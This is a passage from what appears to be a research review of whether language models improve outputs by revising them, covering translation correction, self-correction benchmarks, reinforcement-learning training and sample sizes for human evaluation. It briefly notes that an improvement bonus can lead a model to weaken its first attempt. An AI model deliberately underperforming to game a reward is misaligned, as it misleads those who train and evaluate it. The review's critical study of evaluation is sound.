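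In that scenario the system would also keep the original about half the time, and it did so in 47% of cases. But the new version could really have been better about half the time, so the even split doesn't prove that the choices were random. Some real improvement is likely, since the originals came from 38 systems of varying quality. However, the baseline that translated everything from scratch gained nothing on average, which suggests that most of the winner's gain came from the selection step. The comparison is imperfect because the baseline used a different model.

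Lavie and colleagues also divided the test set into 160 batches to check whether the ranking was consistent. The winner had the highest COMET gain in 157 of them. This rules out a lucky sample of texts as the reason for the win, but not a bias in COMET, because COMET scored every batch.

The gain also falls short of the relevant cutoff. In the 2025 data, a COMETKiwi22 difference must reach 0.048 before a significant difference in human ratings is 80% likely. That is more than twice the winner's gain of 0.0201, and the largest gain, in Icelandic, was only 0.037. The lower cutoff of 0.017, which the winner's gain would pass, is for a different model, COMET22. The 2025 cutoff for COMETKiwi22 comes from the same campaign and similar translations, so it is a better guide than the older data from Kocmi and colleagues. The gain would look convincing in that data, where a COMETKiwi22 difference of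 0.0118 corresponds to 95% agreement with people.

Unchanged translations lower the average gain here too. The gain per translation, counting only the 3,171 or so that the winner replaced, is about 0.038, which is still below 0.048. Neither set of cutoffs accounts for a system that chooses its output with the same metric that scores it. For example, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that Unbabel-Tower70B, which selected its translations with a metric, dominated all the automatic metrics in the 2024 competition but was less dominant in the human evaluation.

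BLEURT provides a partial check, since the winner did not use it for selection. The average gain of 0.010 comes mostly from Icelandic, where BLEURT rose by 0.053. In the other five languages it rose by 0.002 on average, and for Czech and Chinese it fell slightly. The new translations may therefore have been better in Icelandic and about as good as the originals elsewhere. The chrF changes that Lavie and colleagues report are not much help, because the winner's change is exactly zero in five languages, which can't be right for a system that replaced half of its translations.

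Reading the translations would be a better test. Padmanabhan prints a Chinese example, from a text about PlayStation controllers, in which the fresh translation scored highest, raising the score from 0.7751 to 0.7797. But the fresh translation has errors that the original doesn't. It translates "bumpers" with a word for shock absorbers, where the original uses the usual Chinese term for a controller's shoulder buttons. It also turns "face buttons" into buttons for a person's face. One example can't show how often this happened, but a Chinese reader who plays video games would probably have preferred the original, which the system rejected.

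Padmanabhan presents the method partly as a way to find out how high selection can push a metric, calls it impractical because it wastes computation, and notes that without human evaluation nobody can confirm that the translations improved. A blind human comparison of the corrected translations with the original ones would show whether they did.

WMT appears to have dropped the correction task in 2026. Correction was its third evaluation task in 2025, but WMT (2026) lists detecting error-free segments as the third task. Systems now have to determine whether a translation contains any errors, without fixing them. This tests whether they can recognize when a translation needs no changes, one of the skills that earlier post-editing systems lacked.

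### Refined translations judged by people

Human judgments are available for a simpler kind of revision. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 translate 200 passages in each of seven language directions and then revise its own translations for up to four rounds. In each round the model saw the source text and its latest translation, but no earlier conversation. One prompt asked for a better translation. Another also labelled the existing one a "bad translation", whatever its quality.

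In the four directions tested most fully, the plain prompt lowered BLEU by between 1.0 and 7.8 points, while reference-free COMET rose in three and fell very slightly in the fourth. When the model refined the translations of six competition systems and a human translation, BLEU also fell for all seven, by up to a third, while reference-free COMET rose for five.

Chen and colleagues used the "bad translation" prompt for the human evaluation. Native speakers compared 50 first translations in each language direction with their refined versions and chose the more fluent and natural one or declared a tie. They did not see the source text. The judges worked in language technology but did not know the study's purpose.

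| Direction | BLEU | COMET, with reference | COMET, without | Refined more fluent | Tie | First more fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 30.9 → 22.9 | 0.861 → 0.845 | 0.113 → 0.116 | 28 | 3 | 19 |
| English to German | 25.4 → 22.5 | 0.843 → 0.821 | 0.108 → 0.093 | 15 | 23 | 12 |
| Chinese to English | 25.6 → 24.8 | 0.820 → 0.854 | 0.087 → 0.113 | 29 | 5 | 16 |
| English to Chinese | 29.3 → 29.3 | 0.830 → 0.840 | 0.076 → 0.088 | 23 | 17 | 10 |

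The judges preferred the refined version in 95 of the 200 pairs and the first attempt in 57, so the discernible share for fluency was 76% and the net improvement was 19%. If each preference were a coin flip, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. The judges favoured the refined versions in every direction, including English to German, where all three metrics fell.

However, the scores and the human judgments don't cover quite the same texts. For each translation direction, Chen and colleagues report scores for the round with the highest reference-free COMET. They therefore also select with a metric and then report it, though they choose one round per direction rather than one version per passage. The judges always saw the first round, so the table can't show whether a larger score gain went with a clearer human preference.

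Fluency is only part of translation quality. In a second comparison, bilingual judges also saw the source text and chose the better translation overall. This comparison covered only Chinese and English because bilingual judges were hard to find.

| Direction | Refined better | Tie | First better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 12 | 31 | 7 |
| English to Chinese | 14 | 25 | 11 |

Here the discernible share drops to 44% and the net improvement to 8%. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 18 would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that refinement made the translations more natural without lowering their overall quality, but the results don't establish that it made them better overall. The earlier Yoruba study also found no measurable reduction in errors after ten rounds of refinement.

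The human references help explain the fall in BLEU, which measures how much wording a translation shares with them. Judges who compared refined translations into English with the references found the refined version more fluent in 75 of 100 cases and the reference more fluent in 20.

Two further experiments tested whether the model was using its first attempt. In one, the prompt initially contained a random sentence in place of the translation, again labelled "bad translation". Both COMET scores were lower than with a real first attempt in all four directions. This suggests that the model drew on its first attempt rather than simply translating afresh, although the irrelevant sentence may also have confused it. In the other, the model paraphrased its translation without seeing the source text. Reference-based COMET fell in every direction, and in most cases scores kept falling with each further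 round as the meaning drifted.

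## Second answers to questions with known solutions

When a question has a known answer, the metric compares the model's answer with the key. It can score an answer incorrectly if the format is unexpected, but otherwise a higher score means that more answers are right, and nobody has to inspect them to confirm it. It remains unclear whether the model gained by correcting its first answer or by solving the question again, much as the winning system in the translation-correction task retranslated texts instead of editing them.

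### Three early objections

Much of the doubt about self-correction goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Its first objection was to using the answer key during revision, as described earlier. The results below are from models that answered a question, reviewed their answer and tried again without the key.

| Model | Questions | First attempt | After one revision | After two |
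|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | School mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions probably dropped so sharply because the wrong options in that test often look plausible, so a request to find problems with an answer can push the model towards another option. The wording of the request also mattered. When the prompt asked Llama 2 to verify its answer and explain why it was correct or not, its mathematics score fell by 4 points in the first round instead of 18.5.

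The second objection concerned the number of responses used. In one method, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each problem for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem, and solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems. Taking a majority vote over nine independent responses, a method called *self-consistency*, solved 88.2%.

The third was that poor instructions had weakened some first attempts. In a writing task with a list of concepts to include, Self-Refine had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its feedback prompt stated the requirements more clearly than its first prompt. With a clearer first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1.

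### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ning and colleagues' four conditions are a more systematic way to find out where a gain comes from. In the example at the start of this report, the reviewing model was far stronger than the model that wrote the drafts. In their other pair, which is closer in ability, Gemini Flash Lite drafted answers to the same 198 graduate-level science questions and GPT-5-mini reviewed them.

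| Condition | Model that answers | What it receives | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Gemini Flash Lite | The question | 122 (61.6%) |
| Revision | GPT-5-mini | The question, the draft and a request to review it | 157 (79.3%) |
| Re-solving | GPT-5-mini | The question | 151 (76.3%) |
| Empty draft | GPT-5-mini | The question, a placeholder and the same request | 148 (74.7%) |

The placeholder looks like a real answer, with two reasons and a letter, but the reasons are generic and the letter is arbitrary. Comparing it with the real draft therefore isolates the effect of what the draft says. The gain of 35 questions splits as follows:

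- re-solving, 151 − 122 = +29 questions (14.6 points)
- the review prompt and placeholder, or *scaffold*, 148 − 151 = −3 (−1.5 points)
- the content of the draft, 157 − 148 = +9 (4.5 points)

Ning and colleagues tested each part using only the questions on which two conditions gave different results. GPT-5-mini got 16 questions right only with the real draft and 7 only with the placeholder, a split that would occur by chance about one time in ten. Only the re-solving effect is statistically significant.

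The published counts for individual questions show that revision corrected 51 of the 76 wrong drafts and spoiled 16 of the 122 right ones. Re-solving without the draft got 45 of the 76 right and also missed 16 of the 122, so GPT-5-mini lost as many right answers with the draft as without it. Overall, revision got six more questions right than re-solving, a difference that could easily be chance.

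The table gives the split in percentage points for two other sets of questions. In pair 2, GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and Gemini Flash reviewed them.

| Questions | Pair | Total gain | Re-solving | Scaffold | Draft content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (451 expert-level questions) | 1 | +7.5 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| | 2 | +26.2 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (1,054 programming problems) | 1 | +33.3 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
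| | 2 | +49.6 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

Re-solving explains most of the gain on the multiple-choice exam, as it did on the science questions. On programming problems, the largest part of the gain comes from the scaffold, and real drafts lowered the score. GPT-5-mini solved 87.0% of the problems when it "reviewed" an empty function and 83.9% when it reviewed Gemini Flash Lite's code. The loss grew with difficulty, from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviewer stayed too close to the structure of a flawed program instead of starting again.

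It is less clear why an empty function helps so much. Ning and colleagues suggest that it leads the model to write a complete program that reads its input and prints its output correctly. If so, part of the scaffold effect comes from fixing the format, because GPT-5-mini may have been able to solve a problem but failed to submit a program that ran. A more generic placeholder without the required function name did almost as well, at 86.4%. But no condition used the review prompt without a draft, so the request to review carefully could explain the gain just as well as the placeholder.

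The smaller effects could also partly reflect chance variation between runs. GPT-5-mini answered the programming problems directly in two parts of the experiment, with the same prompt, and solved 61.1% in one and 59.5% in the other. The 7.9-point harm in pair 2 is well above this 1.6-point difference, but the 3.1-point harm in pair 1 is not much larger.

Ning and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the weaker model reviewed the stronger one's drafts. On the science questions, Gemini Flash Lite scored 72.2% with GPT-5-mini's draft and 57.6% with the placeholder, so good drafts helped. However, the drafts themselves had scored 77.3%, so leaving them unchanged would have been better. In the other pair, GPT-4o-mini's review lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 57.6%. In programming, by contrast, the weaker reviewers raised the stronger models' scores by 5.1 and 7.9 points.

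### People and models with the same chance to revise

Two different models took part in each of those experiments. Tao and colleagues tested models on their own answers and gave people the same tasks. The people were non-expert crowdworkers, usually about five per question. There were three tasks:

- guessing the rating from 1 to 10 that accompanied a film review (908 reviews)
- deciding which of four lines of reasoning leads to a given answer to a mathematics question (709 questions)
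- answering open questions about the order of events (250 questions, with an LLM judge deciding which answers were correct)

They measured the change as *reflection gain*, the difference between the second and first scores divided by the size of the first:

reflection gain = (second score − first score) / |first score| × 100%

A rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% is therefore a reflection gain of 10%. For the film ratings, where the measure is the average squared error, a smaller error counts as a gain.

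| | Film ratings, squared error | Gain | Mathematics, % correct | Gain | Order of events, % correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | −5.1% | 75.0 → 74.3 | −1.0% | 45.6 → 46.4 | +1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | −11.5% | 77.6 → 77.5 | 0.0% | 49.2 → 48.4 | −1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | −29.2% | 82.9 → 81.5 | −1.7% | 53.6 → 54.8 | +2.2% |
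| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | −14.8% | 80.1 → 78.7 | −1.8% | 52.8 → 52.8 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | −8.4% | 94.8 → 95.3 | +0.6% | 53.6 → 52.0 | −3.0% |
| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 | +17.8% | 83.0 → 88.0 | +6.0% | 38.2 → 40.0 | +4.7% |
| People, majority vote | 1.750 → 1.510 | +13.7% | 90.3 → 97.6 | +8.1% | 44.8 → 58.0 | +29.5% |

People improved on every task and no model did. A revision is *beneficial* if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, or moves a rating closer to the true value, and *harmful* if it does the opposite. People revised less often than the models, but more of their revisions were beneficial. The models made beneficial and harmful revisions at similar rates.

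To test whether seeing the first attempt had any effect, Tao and colleagues had each model answer all the questions ten more times from scratch and ten times with its first attempt in view. On the film ratings, all five models did worse with the first attempt in view. On the mathematics questions, four models showed no significant difference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82.9% to 80.9%.

Claude did better on questions about the order of events, rising from 53.0% to 54.8% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.9 to 2.8 points). Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly over a fresh attempt, but their table marks this gain as significant (p = 0.002). A p-value this low would be unusual even as the lowest of 15 comparisons. However, the gain is only four or five questions, and the interval accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of questions.

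Part of the damage to the film ratings came from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When a neutral prompt asked for a change only if there was a specific error, the models revised much less and did less damage, though they still did some.

The human results have weaknesses too. The comparison with fresh attempts covers only the models, so people might have improved just as much by answering again without seeing their first answers. The majority-vote figures may also benefit from extra votes, since in the data on agreement between annotators, the second round has about twice as many answers per question as the first. The additional answers come from people who revised someone else's answer. The individual averages are safer evidence, but if they also include those people, some of the improvement came from seeing another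 person's opinion.

An appendix reports a repeat of the mathematics test with two newer models, over five runs. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.78% to 96.36%, a change small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2's fell from 84.21% to 83.14%, which is probably a real decline, of about eight questions in 709.

### Why noticing errors may not be enough

On the mathematics questions, the models did show some ability to recognise their mistakes. They changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, yet they gained almost nothing. The reason is that an accurate model has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. If *a* is the accuracy of the first attempt, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

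change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, then changes 6 of its 20 wrong answers and 4 of its 80 right ones. It has changed wrong answers at six times the rate of right ones (30% against 5%). But the 4 right answers it changed are now wrong, so it must correct at least 4 of the 6 wrong ones to break even. If it guesses among the three remaining options, it will correct 2 on average, and its score will fall to 78.

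Even when Tao and colleagues told the models that their first answer was wrong, the models corrected fewer than half of their mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3%, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, and GPT-4o's rate is what guessing would achieve. Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%, so they must often have repeated their first answer. All the models still benefited overall from being told which answers were right, because they then left almost all of those unchanged.

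The formula also gives the first-attempt accuracy above which revision starts to do harm, which is *f*/(*f* + *b*). Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. With Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its own draft, the model fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. If those rates held everywhere, this method would help models less than about 84% accurate and harm more accurate ones. With RARR, which looks up outside sources, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, which raises the threshold to 91%.

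This may be one reason why Tie and colleagues found little benefit for DeepSeek-V3, which already scored above 85% on four of their seven test sets. Across all the models they tested, Self-Refine raised scores by an average of between 1.1 and 8.2 points on five of the test sets, which is much more encouraging than the 2023 results. The average gain on graduate-level science questions was 22.1 points, but that figure is hard to believe. The average first score on those questions was 18.6%, and one model scored only 7.5%, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. The scoring program may have failed to read many first answers, the problem Chen and colleagues identified in their work on format repair.

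Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to fix. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a 2026 study by Li found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. Tao and colleagues measured higher recovery rates in stronger models, but their models had been told which answers were wrong.

### Does revision need outside information?

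Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation for the models' failure. A model produces its first attempt from the question, so the attempt adds no information about the correct answer. They conclude that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the answer without new information from outside, such as a search result or a hint.

This would be true of a reasoner with unlimited time, but real reasoners can benefit from more computation. The number 8,051 fully determines its two prime factors, so learning them adds no information in this sense, but most people would need several minutes to find them. Once someone has written down a pair such as "83 × 97", they can find out whether it is right with a single multiplication. A first attempt can therefore help by recording a result that is easier to check than to find.

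The study's evidence doesn't establish the general claim either. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of information gain is accuracy, or squared error, on another scale, so it isn't separate evidence about information. And if no one could improve an answer without outside help, people who revised their own answers could not have improved them.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on satisfiability (SAT) problems, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Each problem is a list of logical conditions, and the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that all the conditions hold. The table compares results on SAT with results on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. "Fixed" and "spoiled" are percentages of all questions.

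| Model | SAT | Fixed | Spoiled | Exam | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

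Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on the logic problems and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the exam, the models introduced more than half as many errors as they fixed. Some of the gain on the exam could also come from switching answers at random, because a model that gets 10% of multiple-choice questions right is usually below chance.

Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with fresh attempts. Chance alone can't explain the SAT results, because the models retried every problem, not just the ones they got wrong. But the second prompt may simply have led the models to work harder. The study lacked a control in which the first prompt included an instruction to check the answer before submitting it, which would address the 2023 objection about weak first prompts.

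They also had two LLM judges rate how easy it was to check answers in different parts of a broad reasoning test. The average gain from revision tended to be larger where checking was easier (rank correlation 0.65). Revision can lower scores when there is no clear standard, as in the word game Codenames, which has no single correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889, although the other four models improved.

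### Training a model to correct itself

A model that can't correct itself when asked may still learn to do so through training. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SCoRe. The model has access to correct answers during training but not during the test, so any gain between its two test attempts comes without outside information.

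The simpler methods tried before SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave its answers alone. This happens easily because two strategies can earn equally high scores on the second answer during training. The model can learn to correct mistakes, or it can learn to give the best possible first answer and then repeat it with superficial changes. SCoRe discourages the second strategy in two stages.

1. The first stage rewards correct second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to those of the untrained model. The model can't improve its second score just by answering better the first time.
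2. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the second attempt's reward minus the first's. Fixing a wrong answer earns extra reward, and spoiling a right one brings a heavy penalty.

The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. "Fixed" and "spoiled" are again percentages of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
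|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points between attempts to a gain of 4.4. Of this improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. On programming problems, the gain between attempts rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, and most of the improvement came from fixing more mistakes.

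A bonus for improvement can also lead a model to weaken its first attempt, as it did in the chart experiment. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale here, since the first mathematics score rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. Still, the fairest comparison is between SCoRe's final answers (64.4%) and those of the model trained to answer once (61.8%). The 2.6-point advantage amounts to 13 problems and is less impressive than the other figures. In programming, SCoRe's first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's (52.4% against 53.7%), but its final answers were much better (64.6% against 56.7%).

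These results are evidence against the general claim that revision can't help without outside information, but they are compatible with the narrower finding that most models gain little when simply asked to look again.

### Telling a model what to fix

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates finding faults from fixing them. Its 1,000 problems range from mathematics to law and essay questions, so some have no single correct answer. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets them all. A model can revise its answer up to four times and may stop earlier.

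None of the 34 models tested gained more than 2.6 points by revising without help, and many scored lower. In *guided refinement*, the researchers told the model after each attempt which criteria it had failed. In a third setting, they showed two models the complete checklist when asking them to revise.

| Model | First attempt | Final, no help | Final, full checklist | Final, told which criteria it failed |
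|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | Not tested | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | Not tested | 98.4% |

With the full checklist, the final scores were 43.6 and 44.5 points higher than without help. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix a problem but struggle to identify what needs fixing. Another test supports this: models given only half of the criteria fixed the problems those criteria covered but made little progress on the rest.

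The size of the jump depends partly on the scoring, because an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. If answers met each of ten criteria 88% of the time, independently, 28% of them would pass. Raising 88% to 97% would lift the pass rate to 74%.

The experiment also doesn't show that a model needs to revise to benefit from the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro made most of its progress when it first saw the checklist, rising from 29.5% to 70.7%, and it might have scored as well if the checklist had been in the original question. For many problems, Lee and colleagues derived the checklist from a reference answer, so some criteria may also have given away part of the solution. Experts approved 96.1% of 854 sampled criteria, which validates the checklists but not GPT-4.1's verdicts.

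Revising without help raised scores more in some subjects than in others. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.8 points on RefineBench as a whole but 13.4 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The mathematics gain, however, amounts to only about four problems out of 30.

The gains may be small partly because models reason less in later attempts. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was 69.7% shorter after the first attempt, and the model mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was consistent instead of correcting it or solving the problem again.

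### The same budget spent on fresh attempts

Even a real gain may not justify the extra computation that revision requires. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven calls to a model, counting the first attempt, and the same number of calls could produce seven independent answers for a majority vote. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) made this comparison with equal numbers of tokens for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Repeated sampling did better than both Self-Refine and Reflexion, a method in which the model writes down lessons from its earlier attempts.

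The trained model did better. Kumar and colleagues found that a majority vote over 32 separate solutions added 7.4 points to accuracy on the mathematics problems. Generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting also used 32 responses, but added 10.5 points.

Two methods from October 2026 combine revision with fresh attempts. One, described in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026), revises a solution until it stops changing, then uses its remaining computation on a new one. Across seven models, it matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks with the same amount of computation. Its main advantage there was speed, as it needed up to 2.4 times fewer sequential steps.

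The other method, *ReAPO* (2026), trains models to retry after a checker has rejected their first answer. With a small model and a few attempts per problem, independent answers worked slightly better than retries. At the largest budget, retries that could see the failed attempt needed about 1.7 times fewer responses to reach the same success rate. This result shows that seeing a failed attempt can help more than starting over, but not that unaided revision works, because the checker supplies outside information.

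Tao and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.2, and Stav and colleagues tested models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and neither team compared revision with a majority vote using the same amount of compute. Voting is also of little use for essays or web pages, because no two attempts are identical and so there is no most common answer.

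## How many changed outputs people need to inspect

Human inspection is slow and expensive, so most researchers inspect only a few outputs. A small check can easily miss a real improvement, and readers may then take the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the work didn't improve.

### Fifty sentences per language

The translation study *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, May 2026) used a check of typical size. It compared a model's translations before and after further training. The change came from training, not from the model revising its own output, but the statistics are the same.

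The training rewarded translations that scored well on COMETKiwi and on a measure of how closely their meaning matched the source. The main evaluation metric was chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts whole words. For each language, one bilingual annotator then compared the old and new translations of 50 sentences, in random order and without labels, and could declare a tie. The published percentages correspond to these counts, with a few judgments missing for Bengali and Polish.

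| Language | chrF++ gain | New better | Old better | Tie | Discernible share | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 34 | 4 | 12 | 76% | +60% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 9 | 14 | 22 | 51% | −11% |
| Turkish | +0.91 | 21 | 21 | 8 | 84% | 0% |
| Polish | +0.41 | 16 | 19 | 11 | 76% | −7% |

The Chinese annotator preferred the new version in 68% of pairs and the old one in 8%. The Bengali annotator slightly preferred the old version, although the new version scored nearly 2 points higher.

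The Turkish annotator had a preference in 84% of pairs, more than in Chinese, but preferred each version equally often. The differences were therefore visible, which doesn't fit Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' conclusion that people can perceive large gains but not small ones. The Chinese result may also be a special case. The original model tends to mix Traditional and Simplified characters, which a reader would notice immediately. Its chrF++ score was also only 13.90, so a gain of 3.94 was a rise of 28%, compared with 4% for Bengali.

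### What fifty comparisons can detect

If readers have no real preference, each of 50 judgments is a coin flip. The share favouring the new version then has a standard error of √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, so in about 95% of such checks the share would fall between 36% and 64%. A result in that range is therefore compatible with no preference.

Ties make the check less precise. The Bengali annotator expressed only 23 preferences, which widens the margin to about 20 points. The annotator preferred the old version 14 to 9, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance four times in ten. The 95% interval for the new version's share of preferences runs from about 22% to 59%, so Bengali readers in general might clearly prefer the old version or modestly prefer the new one.

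An even split in a small sample is also inconclusive. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues take the Turkish and Polish results as a sign that training did not make translations worse, but the 95% interval for net improvement in Turkish is roughly −25% to +25%. They acknowledge that the check was too small to support firm conclusions about small gains. The same caution applies to the finance professionals' nearly equal ratings of two kinds of revision.

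A study's *power* is its chance of finding a significant difference when one really exists. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) explains that power depends on the size of the true difference, how much people's judgments vary and the number of judgments. Fifty judgments without ties give 80% power only if people prefer one version by about 70 to 30. If the true preference is 55 to 45, power falls to about 10%.

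Checks of this size are common. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), the median human evaluation of generated text covers 100 items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 97 human evaluations from a 2019 conference and found that only 24% reported a significance test. Only one of the papers surveyed had calculated statistical power in advance. Larger samples increase power, but slowly. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), going from 100 to 500 summaries raised power from about 20% to 50% for systems 1 to 2 points apart on a reference-based metric.

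### Sample size for a slight preference

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of judgments needed, not counting ties:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the distance from an even split, so a preference of 55 to 45 has a δ of 0.05. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Detecting that preference therefore takes 7.85/(4 × 0.05²), or about 785, changed outputs. Raising the power to 90% increases z₂ to 1.28 and the number of outputs to about 1,050. Halving δ quadruples the number needed.

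A tie doesn't show which version is better, so the total number of pairs people need to inspect is *n* divided by the share of pairs in which they have a preference.

| Preference when people have one | Pairs with no ties | Pairs if 25% are ties | Pairs if 50% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 785 | 1,047 | 1,570 |
| 60 to 40 | 196 | 262 | 392 |
| 65 to 35 | 87 | 116 | 174 |
| 70 to 30 | 49 | 65 | 98 |

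Ties are also more frequent when the preference is slight. Lee analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. The typical tie rate was 11% for well-sampled pairs of models, but 21% for those whose votes were within 10 points of an even split.

The table assumes that ties leave the split among the other pairs unchanged. Detecting a given net improvement *d* instead takes 7.85*s*/*d*² pairs, where *s* is the share of pairs with a preference. A net improvement of 10% takes 785 pairs to detect if there are no ties but only about 390 if half are ties, because the remaining pairs then split 60 to 40 instead of 55 to 45.

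Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. If 56% of 50 readers prefer the revision, the formula gives about 730 judgments at 90% power. But the pilot's margin of error is 14 points, so the true preference could be 70%, which would need only 66 judgments, or it could favour the original. A pilot is more useful for estimating the tie rate. Researchers can instead choose δ by deciding in advance the smallest preference that would matter to them.

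### Choosing and presenting the pairs

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues drew their sentences from the whole test set, which shows how the change affects an average sentence. If revision leaves most outputs unchanged, people waste effort comparing identical pairs. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one system wins 2% of comparisons, loses 1% and ties the rest. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 2,350 random pairs, of which about 70 would show a preference.

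If the ties are outputs that the model returned unchanged, a program can remove them, and people need to read only the 70 or so that changed. The net improvement among these is about 33%, or 1% overall, since only 3% of outputs changed. Deriu and colleagues question whether such a system is really better, so a report should give the net improvement as well as the p-value.

Random order guards against habits such as choosing the first text when in doubt, which would count against the revision if it always came second. LLM judges have similar biases, but researchers can ask them about each pair twice. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) swaps the order the second time and records a tie if the two answers disagree. Giving human readers a tie option keeps guesses from inflating the discernible share.

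Using several annotators keeps one person's taste from deciding the result. Lee gives a formula for judgments that share a common influence, where ρ is the correlation between them and n₀ is the number of independent judgments needed:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

If one annotator makes all the judgments and the correlation between them, ρ, is only 0.001, the number needed rises from 785 to about 3,650. Once ρ exceeds about 0.0013, no number is enough, because further judgments only measure that annotator's taste more precisely. Dividing the work among more annotators solves most of this problem. Even if ρ is 0.01, 28 people who each judge 40 pairs would provide enough information.

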